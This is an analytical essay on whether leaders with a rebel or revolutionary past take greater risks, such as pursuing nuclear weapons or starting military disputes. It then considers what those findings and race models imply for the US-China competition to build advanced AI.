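| A former rebel pursues the bomb | 6% | 3.1% | A difference, by 1.9 to 1 |
| A former rebel does not | 94% | 96.9% | No difference, by 1.03 to 1 |
| Another leader pursues the bomb | 1.3% | 3.1% | No difference, by 2.4 to 1 |
| Another leader does not | 98.7% | 96.9% | A difference, by 1.02 to 1 |

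A year in which a former rebel does not pursue nuclear weapons is almost no evidence against the claim, because very few leaders pursue them in any given year. It would take almost 30 such years to weaken the claim as much as one year of pursuit by a leader who had never been a rebel. The evidence may be weaker still, because this comparison counts each year as a separate decision, and Castro's four decades without a nuclear programme may reflect only one or two.

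Bhutto and Kim Jong-il are therefore harder to reconcile with the claim than Nehru, Castro or al-Sharaa. But the data already include them, and the link still appears. New evidence has to come from leaders since 2000. The claim would be much weaker if former rebels in that group sought the bomb no more often than other leaders in similar circumstances. So far there are too few cases to tell. Qaddafi and Ali Khamenei fit the pattern, while Kim Jong-il and probably Bashar al-Assad do not.

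Restraint by former rebels who had both the means to build a bomb and a strong reason to want one would also be more informative. Al-Sharaa and Castro lacked the means. Nelson Mandela, who had helped found an armed movement against apartheid, inherited a country that had already built and dismantled six bombs, but by 1994 South Africa faced no serious foreign enemy. Nehru in his last two years comes closest to having both.

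Neither threat nor capacity alone separates the leaders who went ahead from those who held back. Castro and al-Sharaa held back, though their enemies were at least as dangerous as Bhutto's. Bhutto went ahead in 1972 with fewer nuclear facilities than Nehru had left to India, and Pakistan obtained abroad much of what it lacked, including centrifuge designs that A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands.

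Fuhrmann and Horowitz's statistics suggest that both conditions matter on average. Going from two to six civilian nuclear assistance agreements more than doubles the probability of pursuit, but a country's income has no clear effect. In a version of the analysis that measures threat by rivalries and recent disputes, each extra dispute a year raises the odds of pursuit by about 59 percent. A rebel past still multiplies the odds by about 5.6, so differences in measured threat do not account for the link between a rebel past and pursuit.

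## Why rebels and revolutionaries might take greater risks

The threats that researchers have measured explain little of the link between a rebel past and pursuing nuclear weapons, so most of it remains unexplained. The five explanations introduced at the start all predict that former rebels or revolutionary leaders will take greater risks on average, so comparing averages can't show which explanation is right. Their predictions differ on which of these leaders will take the greatest risks, and when.

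| Explanation | What should be true if it is right |
|---|---|
| Selection | Leaders of dangerous rebellions are bolder than leaders of safe ones, whether they won or lost |
| Learning | Leaders whose rebellions succeeded trust force more than those whose rebellions failed |
| Distrust of allies | An ally's nuclear protection dissuades other leaders from seeking the bomb, but not former rebels |
| Ambition and weak constraints | Conflict comes mainly from leaders who want to change the world beyond their borders, and eases when colleagues can overrule them |
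| Hostility from other states | Other states pick fights even with cautious new leaders, especially soon after the takeover |

### Selection

Most rebellions fail. Even weak and corrupt states usually have far more resources than their domestic opponents, as Stephen Walt noted in a passage quoted in Kim's study of mass killing. Cautious people therefore tend to stay out of rebellions, and those who join should be bolder than average.

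Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new information, shows how strong this filter can be. Suppose that 20 percent of politically ambitious people are risk-takers. If 10 percent of the risk-takers would join a dangerous rebellion, but only 1 percent of the cautious people, then:

P(risk-taker | rebel) = (0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.80) = 0.71

The table follows 1,000 such people and adds a safer rebellion, which 5 percent of the cautious people would join.

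| | Risk-takers | Cautious people | Share of risk-takers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Join a safer rebellion | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| Join a dangerous rebellion | 20 | 8 | 71% |
| Reach office, if one dangerous rebel in four does | 5 | 2 | 71% |

In this example, danger raises the share of risk-takers only by keeping cautious people from joining. After people join, a low chance of success does not change that share if it is the same for everyone. If risk-takers expose themselves to more danger and are half as likely as cautious rebels to survive and reach office, their share falls to 56 percent. Kim instead expects risk-takers to be more likely to reach office, because they seize opportunities that cautious rebels miss. If they are twice as likely, their share rises to 83 percent.

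A modest difference in temperament could then produce the gap in disputes. If risk-takers start a dispute in 25 percent of their years in office and cautious leaders in 10 percent, leaders drawn from the whole pool would start a dispute in 13 percent of years and leaders from the dangerous rebellion in 21 percent. The ratio of 1.6 is close to the one Horowitz and Stam estimated. But all these inputs are invented, so the match shows only that selection could be enough to explain the gap.

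Selection does not easily explain Colgan's finding that coup leaders who do not transform their countries are no more aggressive than other leaders. One reply is that coups select for risk-takers less strongly than revolutions do. Kim points out that many coups are short and bloodless, because officers avoid fights that could split the army. By the same reasoning, peaceful protest should select for risk-takers less strongly than guerrilla war. Removing nonviolent leaders from the rebel category should then strengthen the link between being a former rebel and pursuing nuclear weapons, but Fuhrmann and Horowitz found that it made no real difference.

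### Does violence itself change people?

According to the selection explanation, rebels were already bold before they rebelled. Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest that the experience of rebelling may also make them bolder. Economists have tested whether living through violence makes ordinary people more willing to take risks, and their results conflict.

Maarten Voors and colleagues compared villages in Burundi that had seen fighting in the civil war with villages that had not. According to Horowitz and Stam, people from the villages that had seen fighting were more willing to take risks and cared less about the future, but were also more altruistic.

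In *Violence and Risk Preference*, Callen, Isaqzadeh and colleagues (2014) asked people in Afghanistan to choose between gambles and sure payments, after first asking some of them, chosen at random, to recall a frightening experience. Among people who lived near the sites of past attacks, recalling fear increased the preference for a sure payment.

In Kenya, violence after the election of December 2007 interrupted a survey of more than 5,000 young people. *The Impact of Violence on Individual Risk Preferences* (Jakiela and Ozier, 2019) compares those interviewed before the violence with those interviewed after. The later group was much more averse to risk. This design is stronger than comparing villages, because armed groups may choose which villages to attack and the most cautious residents may flee. However, the choices in the survey were hypothetical.

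Emotion might explain part of the disagreement. The psychologists Lerner and Keltner found in 2001 that fear makes people more pessimistic about risks, while anger makes them more optimistic. The Afghan experiment was designed to bring back fear, and many Kenyans had good reason to be afraid when the interviews resumed. In Burundi, several years had passed since most of the fighting. None of these studies was about people who had chosen to fight, let alone led others, so they provide little evidence about how rebellion affects a future president.

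Soldiers are a closer comparison, because many of them go to war under orders. If facing death made people more aggressive, leaders who had seen combat should start more disputes. In Horowitz and Stam's main model, leaders with combat experience have a 13 percent chance of starting a dispute in a given year, compared with 12 percent for leaders who never served in an army, a difference that is not statistically significant. Former rebels have a 17 percent chance. This suggests that a leader's choice to face danger matters more than the experience of it.

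But the figure is 18 percent for leaders who had served without seeing combat, although they had neither volunteered for a rebellion nor survived a battle. Horowitz and Stam attribute this to these leaders being familiar with the use of force but not knowing firsthand the harm it does. A leader can therefore become more willing to use force without becoming more tolerant of personal risk. One can even increase while the other decreases. In a survey of retired American officers by Gregory Brunk and colleagues, those who had been in combat were less sensitive to risk but stricter about when force was justified.

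The pattern for soldiers also depends on the political system. In strict autocracies, leaders with combat experience are about eight percentage points more likely to start a dispute in a given year than similar leaders who never served. Horowitz and Stam argue that such countries promote soldiers who draw aggressive lessons from war, whereas other countries screen them out. This would again be selection, but by the system rather than by individual choice. It doesn't fully explain the pattern, because in autocracies the increase is even larger for leaders who served without seeing combat.

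### Learning from success

A successful rebel may also overestimate the chance of succeeding again. Imagine that 1,000 people each attempt three gambles, with a 20 percent chance of winning each time. Only about eight will win all three. If those eight began with no idea of the odds, a standard formula called Laplace's rule of succession would put their chance of winning the next gamble at (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80 percent, when it is still 20 percent. The estimate is reasonable given the winners' own experience, but it leaves out the roughly 992 people who lost at least once.

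Such a leader need not enjoy risk. Ted Gurr similarly argued in *War, Revolution, and the Growth of the Coercive State* (1988) that rulers who had won and kept power through violence would tend, out of habit, to answer later challenges with violence. Horowitz and Stam also cite laboratory research by Gui Xue and colleagues, in which people who had taken large risks and won were more likely to take them again.

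Learning, unlike selection, predicts that winners and losers will behave differently. Rebel winners look more warlike than rebel losers but do not start more disputes. The evidence from regular wars is also unclear. Among leaders who had seen combat, those who had fought on a winning side have about 2.6 times the odds of starting a war as those with no recorded victory or defeat. The ratio for those who had fought on a losing side is about 2.0, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out either no effect or an effect as large as the winners'.

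Comparing winners with losers also confuses the effects of learning with those of selection. Most people who lose a rebellion never govern, so the few who do may be unusually determined. Adolf Hitler and Hugo Chávez both led failed coups, went to prison and later took office legally. They seem to have learned from failure to seek power by a different route, which is a narrower lesson than distrusting force in general. Winners may also learn narrow lessons. A leader who wins a guerrilla war at home learns little about the chances of winning a tank battle abroad. Even Mao, the leading example of learning from victory, was much less confident about fighting the Americans in October 1950 than this explanation predicts.

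### Distrust of allies

Fuhrmann and Horowitz argue that former rebels have seen how easily a government can fall, and may have fought to free their country from a foreign power. Such leaders should be reluctant to depend on an ally for their country's survival. Park Chung-hee wrote that he wanted a self-ruling South Korea that did not rely too heavily on the United States. De Gaulle kept France in its alliance with the United States but withdrew its forces from NATO's military command, declaring that national defence could only be national.

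In their separate analysis of alliances, protection by a nuclear-armed ally seems to discourage leaders from pursuing the bomb unless they are former rebels. This contrast is the best evidence for the independence explanation because selection and learning do not predict it as directly. But it is still weak evidence, because few former rebels with a nuclear ally ever sought the bomb, and an effect can be statistically clear in one group and unclear in another even when it is about the same size in both. The quality of the protection may also differ. The United States withdrew a division from South Korea in 1971, while Park was in office, so Park's doubts had a more recent cause than the coup of 1961.

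Fuhrmann and Horowitz contrast these leaders with those of Japan, Turkey and West Germany, who relied on American protection. Japan fits reasonably well, but Turkey and West Germany are awkward examples because they had leaders who could count as former rebels and did not seek a bomb. Under Fuhrmann and Horowitz's definition, Turkey's former rebels would include Kenan Evren, who led the 1980 coup, and İsmet İnönü, who fought in the Turkish War of Independence and later led the country when it was in NATO. Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor whose government signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, arguably qualifies too because he had worked underground against the Nazis.

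Distrust of allies also explains only part of what former rebels do. It gives a leader a reason to want nuclear weapons, but no obvious reason to start disputes. A leader who distrusts allies might well avoid conflict, since the country could have to fight alone.

### Ambition and weak constraints

Colgan's theory of revolutionary governments combines three explanations, which Hagerdal lists as revisionist aims, weak limits on the executive, and leaders prone to aggression or risk-taking. A government with all three should be dangerous, but when they occur together it is hard to tell which one matters.

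Ambitious leaders can take risks without liking risk. Someone who badly wants to overturn the regional order may accept a dangerous war, just as a cautious patient may accept dangerous surgery. *Strategic acquiescence* (2026) argues that all revolutionaries try to remake their own countries, but only some try to transform anything beyond them. It cites Iran's attempts to export its revolution as one example of these wider aims. If ambition abroad is why revolutionaries start disputes, those with only domestic aims should be no more likely to start them than ordinary governments. Colgan's measure of revolution cannot test this because it deliberately leaves out foreign policy.

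Kim offers indirect evidence from violence within countries. The study examines when governments in 162 countries began genocide or politicide (the mass killing of people for their political allegiance or position) between 1955 and 2004. Revolutionary leaders were in power for 13 percent of the country-years but began 18 of the 41 mass killings. After adjusting for civil war, income, democracy and political instability, Kim estimates a revolutionary leader's yearly risk of starting one at 1.3 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for other leaders.

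Leaders who had seized power without transforming their countries were not significantly more likely to begin a mass killing than leaders who took office by regular means. The risk under revolutionary leaders also stayed high long after they took power, so the upheaval of their first few years cannot be the only cause.

Kim then divided the revolutionary leaders in two ways. The table shows the results converted to odds ratios, relative to leaders who took office by regular means.

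| Type of revolutionary leader | Odds ratio for beginning a mass killing | Clearly different from 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Has an exclusionary ideology | 7.5 | Yes |
| Has no exclusionary ideology | 1.8 | No |
| Led a violent revolution | 5.7 | Yes |
| Led a nonviolent revolution | 2.5 | No |

An exclusionary ideology justifies persecuting or eliminating whole categories of people. The gap between leaders with and without such an ideology is statistically significant, but the gap between violent and nonviolent revolutionaries is not. This fits ambition better than learning, because learning should have made leaders who had won by violence trust it more. The link remained after controlling for limits on the executive and the type of autocracy, so weak constraints alone do not explain it.

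Mass killing is a special case, however, because an ideology that marks some citizens as enemies gives a leader an obvious reason to kill them, but not necessarily a reason to invade a neighbour. Many revolutionaries have also spent years organising a loyal army or party that will carry out orders to kill, which a general who took power overnight in a coup may lack.

Van Orden (2019), in *The Foreign Policies of Revolutionary Leaders*, proposes that identity and emotion explain why these leaders take risks. In four case studies, the model fitted the Iran–Iraq War and the Gulf War well, but only partly fitted the Cuban Missile Crisis and the start of the Korean War. Saddam Hussein started both of the wars it fitted well, so the model may describe him better than it describes revolutionary leaders in general. All four cases are also confrontations that happened. A harder test would be whether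 the model can be used to identify revolutionary leaders who were provoked but held back.

Weak constraints cannot explain the behaviour of former rebels as a group, because the link between rebel experience and pursuing nuclear weapons also appears outside personalist regimes, and the link with disputes is no stronger in strict autocracies. Weak constraints matter more for revolutionary leaders. *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict* finds that these leaders start more disputes when nobody can overrule them. Constraints may also change differently over time for the two groups. A revolutionary who purges rivals becomes freer to act after several years in power, but Fuhrmann and Horowitz argue that the longer a former rebel serves, the more influence institutions gain and the more the effect of the rebel past fades.

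### Hostility from other states

The hostility explanation starts with how neighbouring states react to a revolution. In *Revolution and War* (1996), Walt applied the idea that states respond to threats and not just to power. How threatening a state is depends on its strength, proximity, ability to attack and apparent intent to do so. A revolution can change all of these within months, and it replaces familiar officials with people foreign governments barely know.

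Walt argues that after a revolution, the new government and its neighbours both make mistakes that encourage them to attack. The revolutionaries think their ideas will spread easily, and their neighbours fear the same thing. The neighbours also believe that the new government is weak and would collapse under pressure. Iran and Iraq held such beliefs in 1980, and both were wrong. In this account, an ordinary leader could end up in a war simply by taking power at the wrong time.

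Earlier research also suggested causes other than the leader. Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* (1979) showed how defeat and competition abroad helped to bring down old governments in France, Russia and China, so international conflict may come before the revolutionary leader. Skocpol later argued that revolutionary governments are especially good at mobilising people for war, which would make them more capable of fighting, regardless of their leaders' temperament. Zeev Maoz, in *Joining the Club of Nations* (1989), found that states born in violent struggles, or transformed by revolution, entered more disputes than states that had developed gradually. That pattern concerns how a state formed, so it could persist under a leader who had never been a rebel.

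Civil war can also lead to conflict between states. *Fighting at Home, Fighting Abroad* (Gleditsch, Salehyan and Schultz, 2008) found that countries with civil wars were substantially more likely to have disputes with other states. The paper's review of individual disputes suggests that most of the extra risk comes from attempts to influence the civil war, such as a neighbour's intervention or a government's pursuit of rebels across a border. Disputes over unrelated issues did not increase. For example, Nicaragua's revolutionary government clashed with Honduras in the 1980s because US-backed rebels had bases there. A dataset could record such a clash as a revolutionary leader's aggression, even though any government fighting those rebels might have crossed the border.

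The evidence on who attacks whom is mixed. Revolutionary governments are more often on the defending side, but former rebels in general are challenged slightly less often than other leaders. Fuhrmann (2015), in *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*, found an exception among countries able to produce the fuel for a bomb. Outsiders have to guess whether such a country wants a bomb or only nuclear power. Fuhrmann argues that they judge partly by resemblance, and assume the worst about a rebel because he looks like the kind of person who would break rules and build a bomb. In 1961 the CIA wrote that Castro had "a constant need to rebel".

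The study pairs each country that had an enrichment or reprocessing plant, but had not openly tested a bomb, with its neighbours and the major powers. From 1945 to 2000, these other states were 67 percent more likely to start a dispute with such a country if its leader was a former rebel. The estimate adjusts for how many disputes the country had started in the previous five years, so past aggression does not account for it. Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not significantly reduce the likelihood of a dispute.

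There are two reasons for caution. First, the leader's past made no clear difference among established rivals, perhaps because rivals already expect the worst of each other. Second, former rebels are more likely to seek nuclear weapons, and Fuhrmann did not adjust for whether each country was doing so. Some attackers may therefore have been reacting to intelligence about a real programme rather than to the leader's biography.

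A narrower test counted only cases in which a state attacked another's nuclear plants or seriously considered it. The result was not statistically significant at first, partly because the original rules had excluded 21 of the 40 known cases. It became significant when Fuhrmann added Israel's plans to bomb plants in Pakistan, and stayed significant when he also added American plans against China and North Korea. With so few cases, the result depends heavily on which ones are included.

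If outsiders do treat former rebels with more suspicion, the explanations become harder to distinguish. Even if neither side likes taking risks, a threat of attack gives the leader a stronger reason to build nuclear weapons, and the attempt then confirms the outsiders' suspicion.

### Which explanations can researchers separate?

Fuhrmann and Horowitz say that they cannot determine whether risk or independence matters more and that there may be causes they did not identify. Kim says much the same about ideology, attitudes to risk and past experience of violence. Researchers cannot infer a leader's motives from the yes-or-no variables in the data.

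Researchers have had more success separating the effects of leaders from those of events. Colgan and Lucas compared the years immediately after a revolution with its leader's whole time in office. Economic growth fell briefly after the revolution, but the risk of economic sanctions stayed higher for as long as the leader governed. Changes in alliances were associated with both the revolution and the leader. The upheaval therefore cannot explain all of these effects. However, other states impose sanctions, so the link between sanctions and the leader could reflect provocation by the leader, prejudice by other states, or both.

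Both Colgan and Kim found a higher risk only among leaders who had transformed their countries, not among those who had only seized power. These findings do not show whether the leaders' ambition, their ideology or the organisation they bring with them is responsible.

Among the wider group of former rebels, distrust of allies could explain the pursuit of nuclear weapons but not the disputes. A tolerance for risk could explain both, which makes it the simpler explanation. That is only weak evidence for it, because the two patterns could easily have separate causes.

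Selection and learning are the hardest two explanations to separate. The clearest test would measure people's willingness to take risks before they joined a rebellion and again after it ended, but nobody collects this data on future leaders. A more practical test would find rebellions that succeeded or failed largely by chance, such as coups decided by whether one message arrived, and compare the participants who later governed. If the winners became more aggressive than the losers, learning would be the better explanation. If both groups were equally aggressive, and more so than similar politicians who had refused to join, selection would be the better explanation. The existing lists of leaders who won or lost rebel wars are too short for this test, and few of those wars were decided by chance.

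## What the findings say about states racing to build advanced AI

The findings about former rebels apply directly to a race for advanced AI only if a former rebel governs one of the countries in it. Two countries have most of the hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself.

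### Who governs the leading AI states

| Country | Share of AI computing power | Leader in December 2026 | Former rebel? | Revolutionary leader? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | Donald Trump | No (inferred) | No (inferred) |
| China | About 10% | Xi Jinping | No (inferred) | No (inferred) |

Both codings are inferred because the published lists of former rebels and revolutionary leaders stop in 2000 and 2004.

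Trump won two elections. The only doubt about whether he counts as a rebel concerns January 2021, when supporters stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from confirming Joe Biden's victory. Colorado's supreme court found in 2023 that Trump had engaged in insurrection. The US Supreme Court reversed the decision to keep him off the ballot without ruling on that finding. Trump was president during the attack, so even on the Colorado court's account he was trying to stay in power, not to overthrow a government from outside. Most coders would probably not count this as rebellion, although Fuhrmann and Horowitz's broad definition leaves some room for argument.

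Xi is easier to classify. He was born in 1953, four years after the Communists won the civil war, and rose through party posts to become the party's leader in 2012. His father, Xi Zhongxun, was a revolutionary who helped found the Communist base in the north-west where the Long March ended.

Xi, like Kim Jong-il, is the son of a revolutionary but not a former rebel himself. He never chose to join a dangerous rebellion, so the selection argument does not apply to him, and he has no experience of winning one to learn from. He may have absorbed his parents' beliefs about force, but his childhood could also have taught him to fear upheaval. Mao purged Xi's father in 1962, and during the Cultural Revolution the teenage Xi was sent to work in a poor village.

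The link between a rebel past and risk-taking therefore does not directly predict anything about the present race. Research on personalist regimes may be more relevant to China, which abolished its two-term limit on the presidency in 2018. Personalist dictators start more disputes than some other autocrats, whether or not they were ever rebels. But to apply that research, scholars would have to judge how far other Chinese leaders can still restrain Xi, which is hard to do from outside while he is in office.

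### How large is China's disadvantage?

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres. They used satellite images to count the cooling units on its buildings, then estimated how much power the computers inside could use and how many chips that would run. They arrived at the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing capacity.

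The margin of error for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye thought only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. They expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

China lacks advanced chips more than it lacks buildings or electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi 2026) puts China's total data-centre capacity at more than 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. But American export controls limit the chips China can buy or make. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025.

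Computing power is only one measure of who is ahead. Everlyn and colleagues place China at the frontier of the race to build models, citing GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3. Both have open weights, so anyone can download and run them.

### A bomb programme and an AI industry

The decision to build a nuclear weapon belongs to a government. Fuhrmann and Horowitz know of no country that has made a sustained effort to build one without its leader's backing. Officials sometimes do related work on their own authority, as when members of India's atomic energy commission decided in 1969 to build a small reactor without asking Indira Gandhi. But national leaders usually decide whether to make a weapon, even in democracies, where the secrecy of nuclear programmes gives them unusual freedom.

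Companies build most frontier AI (the most capable models), largely for profit. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A president can speed up or slow this industry through export controls, regulation and military contracts, but it would exist even if no president had decided to create it. If AI development selects for people who tolerate risk, it may do so among company founders, who are not in datasets of national leaders.

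The aim of AI development is also less clear than that of a nuclear weapons programme, which succeeds when it produces a working bomb. An AI company may want to sell software, automate research or build a system that surpasses people at everything, and the same model can serve civilian and military purposes. Researchers who wanted to code "pursuit of advanced AI" would first have to decide which of these aims and uses count.

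A leader who seeks nuclear weapons risks sanctions and attacks that fall mostly on their own country. If developers lose control of an advanced AI system, people everywhere could suffer, including those in countries that took every precaution. That danger would also come from building the system, more than from other states' attempts to prevent it. A leader's willingness to defy sanctions is therefore poor evidence of how they would weigh the risk of a global disaster.

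The closest nuclear parallel to a race for advanced AI is the wartime race against Germany. The United States and Britain entered it under leaders who had never been rebels. Joseph Stalin and Mao Zedong, who pursued nuclear weapons later, were former rebels, but they too were responding to a rival that was ahead.

Fuhrmann and Horowitz's theory might apply to AI better in what it says about distrust of foreign protection than in what it says about risk. A leader with that distrust might also dislike depending on foreign chips or models. But American export controls are a simpler explanation for China's drive to make its own chips. Iran's nuclear self-reliance similarly followed the loss of foreign suppliers.

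### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers a simple model for thinking about where a leader's attitude to risk would matter. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

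A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more than letting a rival win. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss:

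*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. The table shows results for other cases, calculated from the model's formulas with μ still at 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
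| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity makes a disaster more likely in every column, and so does adding teams in these examples. Raising μ lowers the risk, because a team gains less by cutting corners when skill matters more. The risk is lowest when teams know neither their own skill nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is close behind, has a stronger reason to take chances.

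The race hurts the teams themselves. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model with a formula for each team's expected payoff. With two teams, full enmity and no information, each team's expected payoff is 0.25, but it would be 0.5 if both took full precautions. Neither team can safely take full precautions alone, because the other could then win by taking fewer.

### Where a leader's attitude to risk would enter

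The model has no separate term for risk tolerance, but enmity (*e*) partly captures it. A team with *e* = 0.5 values a rival's success at 0.5, so it would prefer to gamble on its own AI only if the chance of success were above 50 percent. A leader who would accept the gamble at 30 percent has an *e* of 0.7. That leader might hate the rival more or just be bolder, but the two are identical in the model. Researchers face the same difficulty with former rebels, whose behaviour could come from ambition or a taste for risk.

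Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity. Solving the two-team case again with different values, and no information about capability, shows how much one leader could matter:

| Enmity of the two teams | Safety levels | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 and 1 | 0.78 and 0.68 | 28% |
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 50% |

Replacing one of two cautious leaders with a bold one raises the risk from zero to 28 percent. Part of the increase comes from the remaining cautious leader, who cuts safety from 1 to 0.78 to keep up.

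The learning explanation holds that former rebels are overconfident. In the model, overconfidence would raise the risk of disaster even if neither team enjoyed risk. If both teams have full enmity and think a disaster is a fifth less likely than it really is, they cut their precautions until the true risk reaches 75 percent, believing it to be 60 percent.

When everyone knows who is ahead, the runner-up's enmity is especially important because it limits how careful the leading team can be. If the leading team is ahead by 0.3 in capability and the runner-up's enmity is 0.5, the leading team can choose a safety level of 0.6, because the runner-up would gain nothing by cutting corners enough to overtake it. If the runner-up's enmity is 1, the leading team has to reduce its safety level to 0.3.

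On this reasoning, America's large advantage in computing power should give its developers room to be careful, though how much room would depend partly on China's leaders. But an American AI company's closest rival may be another American company, in which case the country's lead would do little to relieve the pressure on the leading company.

These figures illustrate the logic and are not estimates of real risks. Nobody can measure *e* for a government, and assuming that a team chooses all its precautions at once, before the race ends, leaves out years of moves and countermoves.

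### Other models and an experiment

Results from newer models differ on whether a shared danger deters racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that it does not, however large the catastrophe. If a disaster would hurt a country equally no matter who caused it, the prospect of that disaster does not affect its decision about whether to go first. In such a race, even a leader who dreads disaster would have little reason to hold back.

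In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises it, two firms share the danger of a disaster while deciding how fast to advance. They race indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder to keep a steady pace, whereas in the model by Armstrong and colleagues ignorance makes everyone safer. Secrecy may reduce the temptation to gamble in a single contest but make restraint harder to maintain over time.

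The idea that states must race at all is also open to dispute. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of racing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people across most kinds of work) overestimate the benefits of racing and overlook how far it encourages opponents to race too. If so, even a purely self-interested government should seek alternatives. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is more pessimistic about how governments would behave, warning that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

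An experiment suggests that the state of the race may matter more than temperament. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more right away, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. That chance could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

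Players' willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not significantly predict their unsafe choices, and they took unsafe options about as often when the maximum risk was 60 percent as when it was 90 percent. Their opponent's last choice mattered more. In the fullest statistical model, players had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing the unsafe option after a rival's unsafe choice, although the exact ratio depended on the state of the race. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was less consistent across models.

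This fits Iran's record, in which outside pressure explained the timing of decisions better than any leader's biography. But the researchers had not planned the analyses of opponents' moves and race position in advance. Players in the experiment also endangered only themselves when they took risks, and the 338 participants in the main analysis had not spent years competing for power. The results cast doubt on temperament as the main cause of racing, but they cannot rule out that it has an effect among national leaders.

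### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The two governments are talking while they compete. At a summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

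*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Keeping humans "involved" could mean that a person approves every strike or only that someone supervises a system that chooses its own targets. The promise would also be hard to check because it concerns what happens inside each country's chain of command.

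The agreement covers the use of AI in war, so it would not stop either country from cutting corners to build a more powerful system. The safety channel could affect the race more if it builds trust, since Armstrong and colleagues recommend trust-building and joint projects to reduce enmity. It could also backfire if the two sides only learn how close they are. The talks provide little evidence about former rebels, since neither leader is one.

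### Where a leader's past could still matter

Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2015) advise officials to be "especially worried" about nuclear proliferation when a former rebel rules a state, though they note that other factors also matter. Their advice and data concern nuclear weapons, and the model by Armstrong and colleagues has no variable for a leader's past, so applying the findings about rebels to AI is an untested inference.

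The findings would be relevant if a rebellion or coup brought down the government of a country with advanced AI, such as the United States or China. The new ruler would be a former rebel with access to an enormous amount of computing power. The evidence would be most worrying if that ruler also set out to transform the country and nobody could overrule the ruler's decisions. Colgan found no unusual aggression among leaders who seized power without remaking their countries.

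AI could also make a seizure of power weaker evidence that a leader tolerates risk. If machines could do work that now requires soldiers and officials, a coup might need fewer accomplices and involve less personal danger, so more cautious people might attempt one. But a ruler who needed fewer people's cooperation would also face fewer people able to refuse an order. That lack of constraint could make the ruler dangerous even without an unusual appetite for risk.

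Former rebels elsewhere may obtain strong models without joining the race to build them. A government like Ahmed al-Sharaa's in Syria has no prospect of matching American data centres, but it could download an open-weight model. It would still need chips to run the model on a large scale. Downloading a model takes much less commitment than a bomb programme, so it would reveal little about a leader's boldness. The findings on military disputes would be more useful than those on nuclear weapons, because the main question would be whether the leader used the model to threaten or attack another state.

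A leader's past could also affect how rivals interpret an AI programme, as Fuhrmann argues it does with nuclear technology. Outsiders can easily misread nuclear technology. In 1972 the US State Department reported no evidence that India had decided to test a nuclear device, but India was already preparing a test and exploded a device two years later.

Besides membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Fuhrmann tested public statements about wanting a bomb and heavy investment in nuclear energy, which should also help outsiders judge a country's intentions. Neither was related to how often nuclear-capable countries became targets of military disputes.

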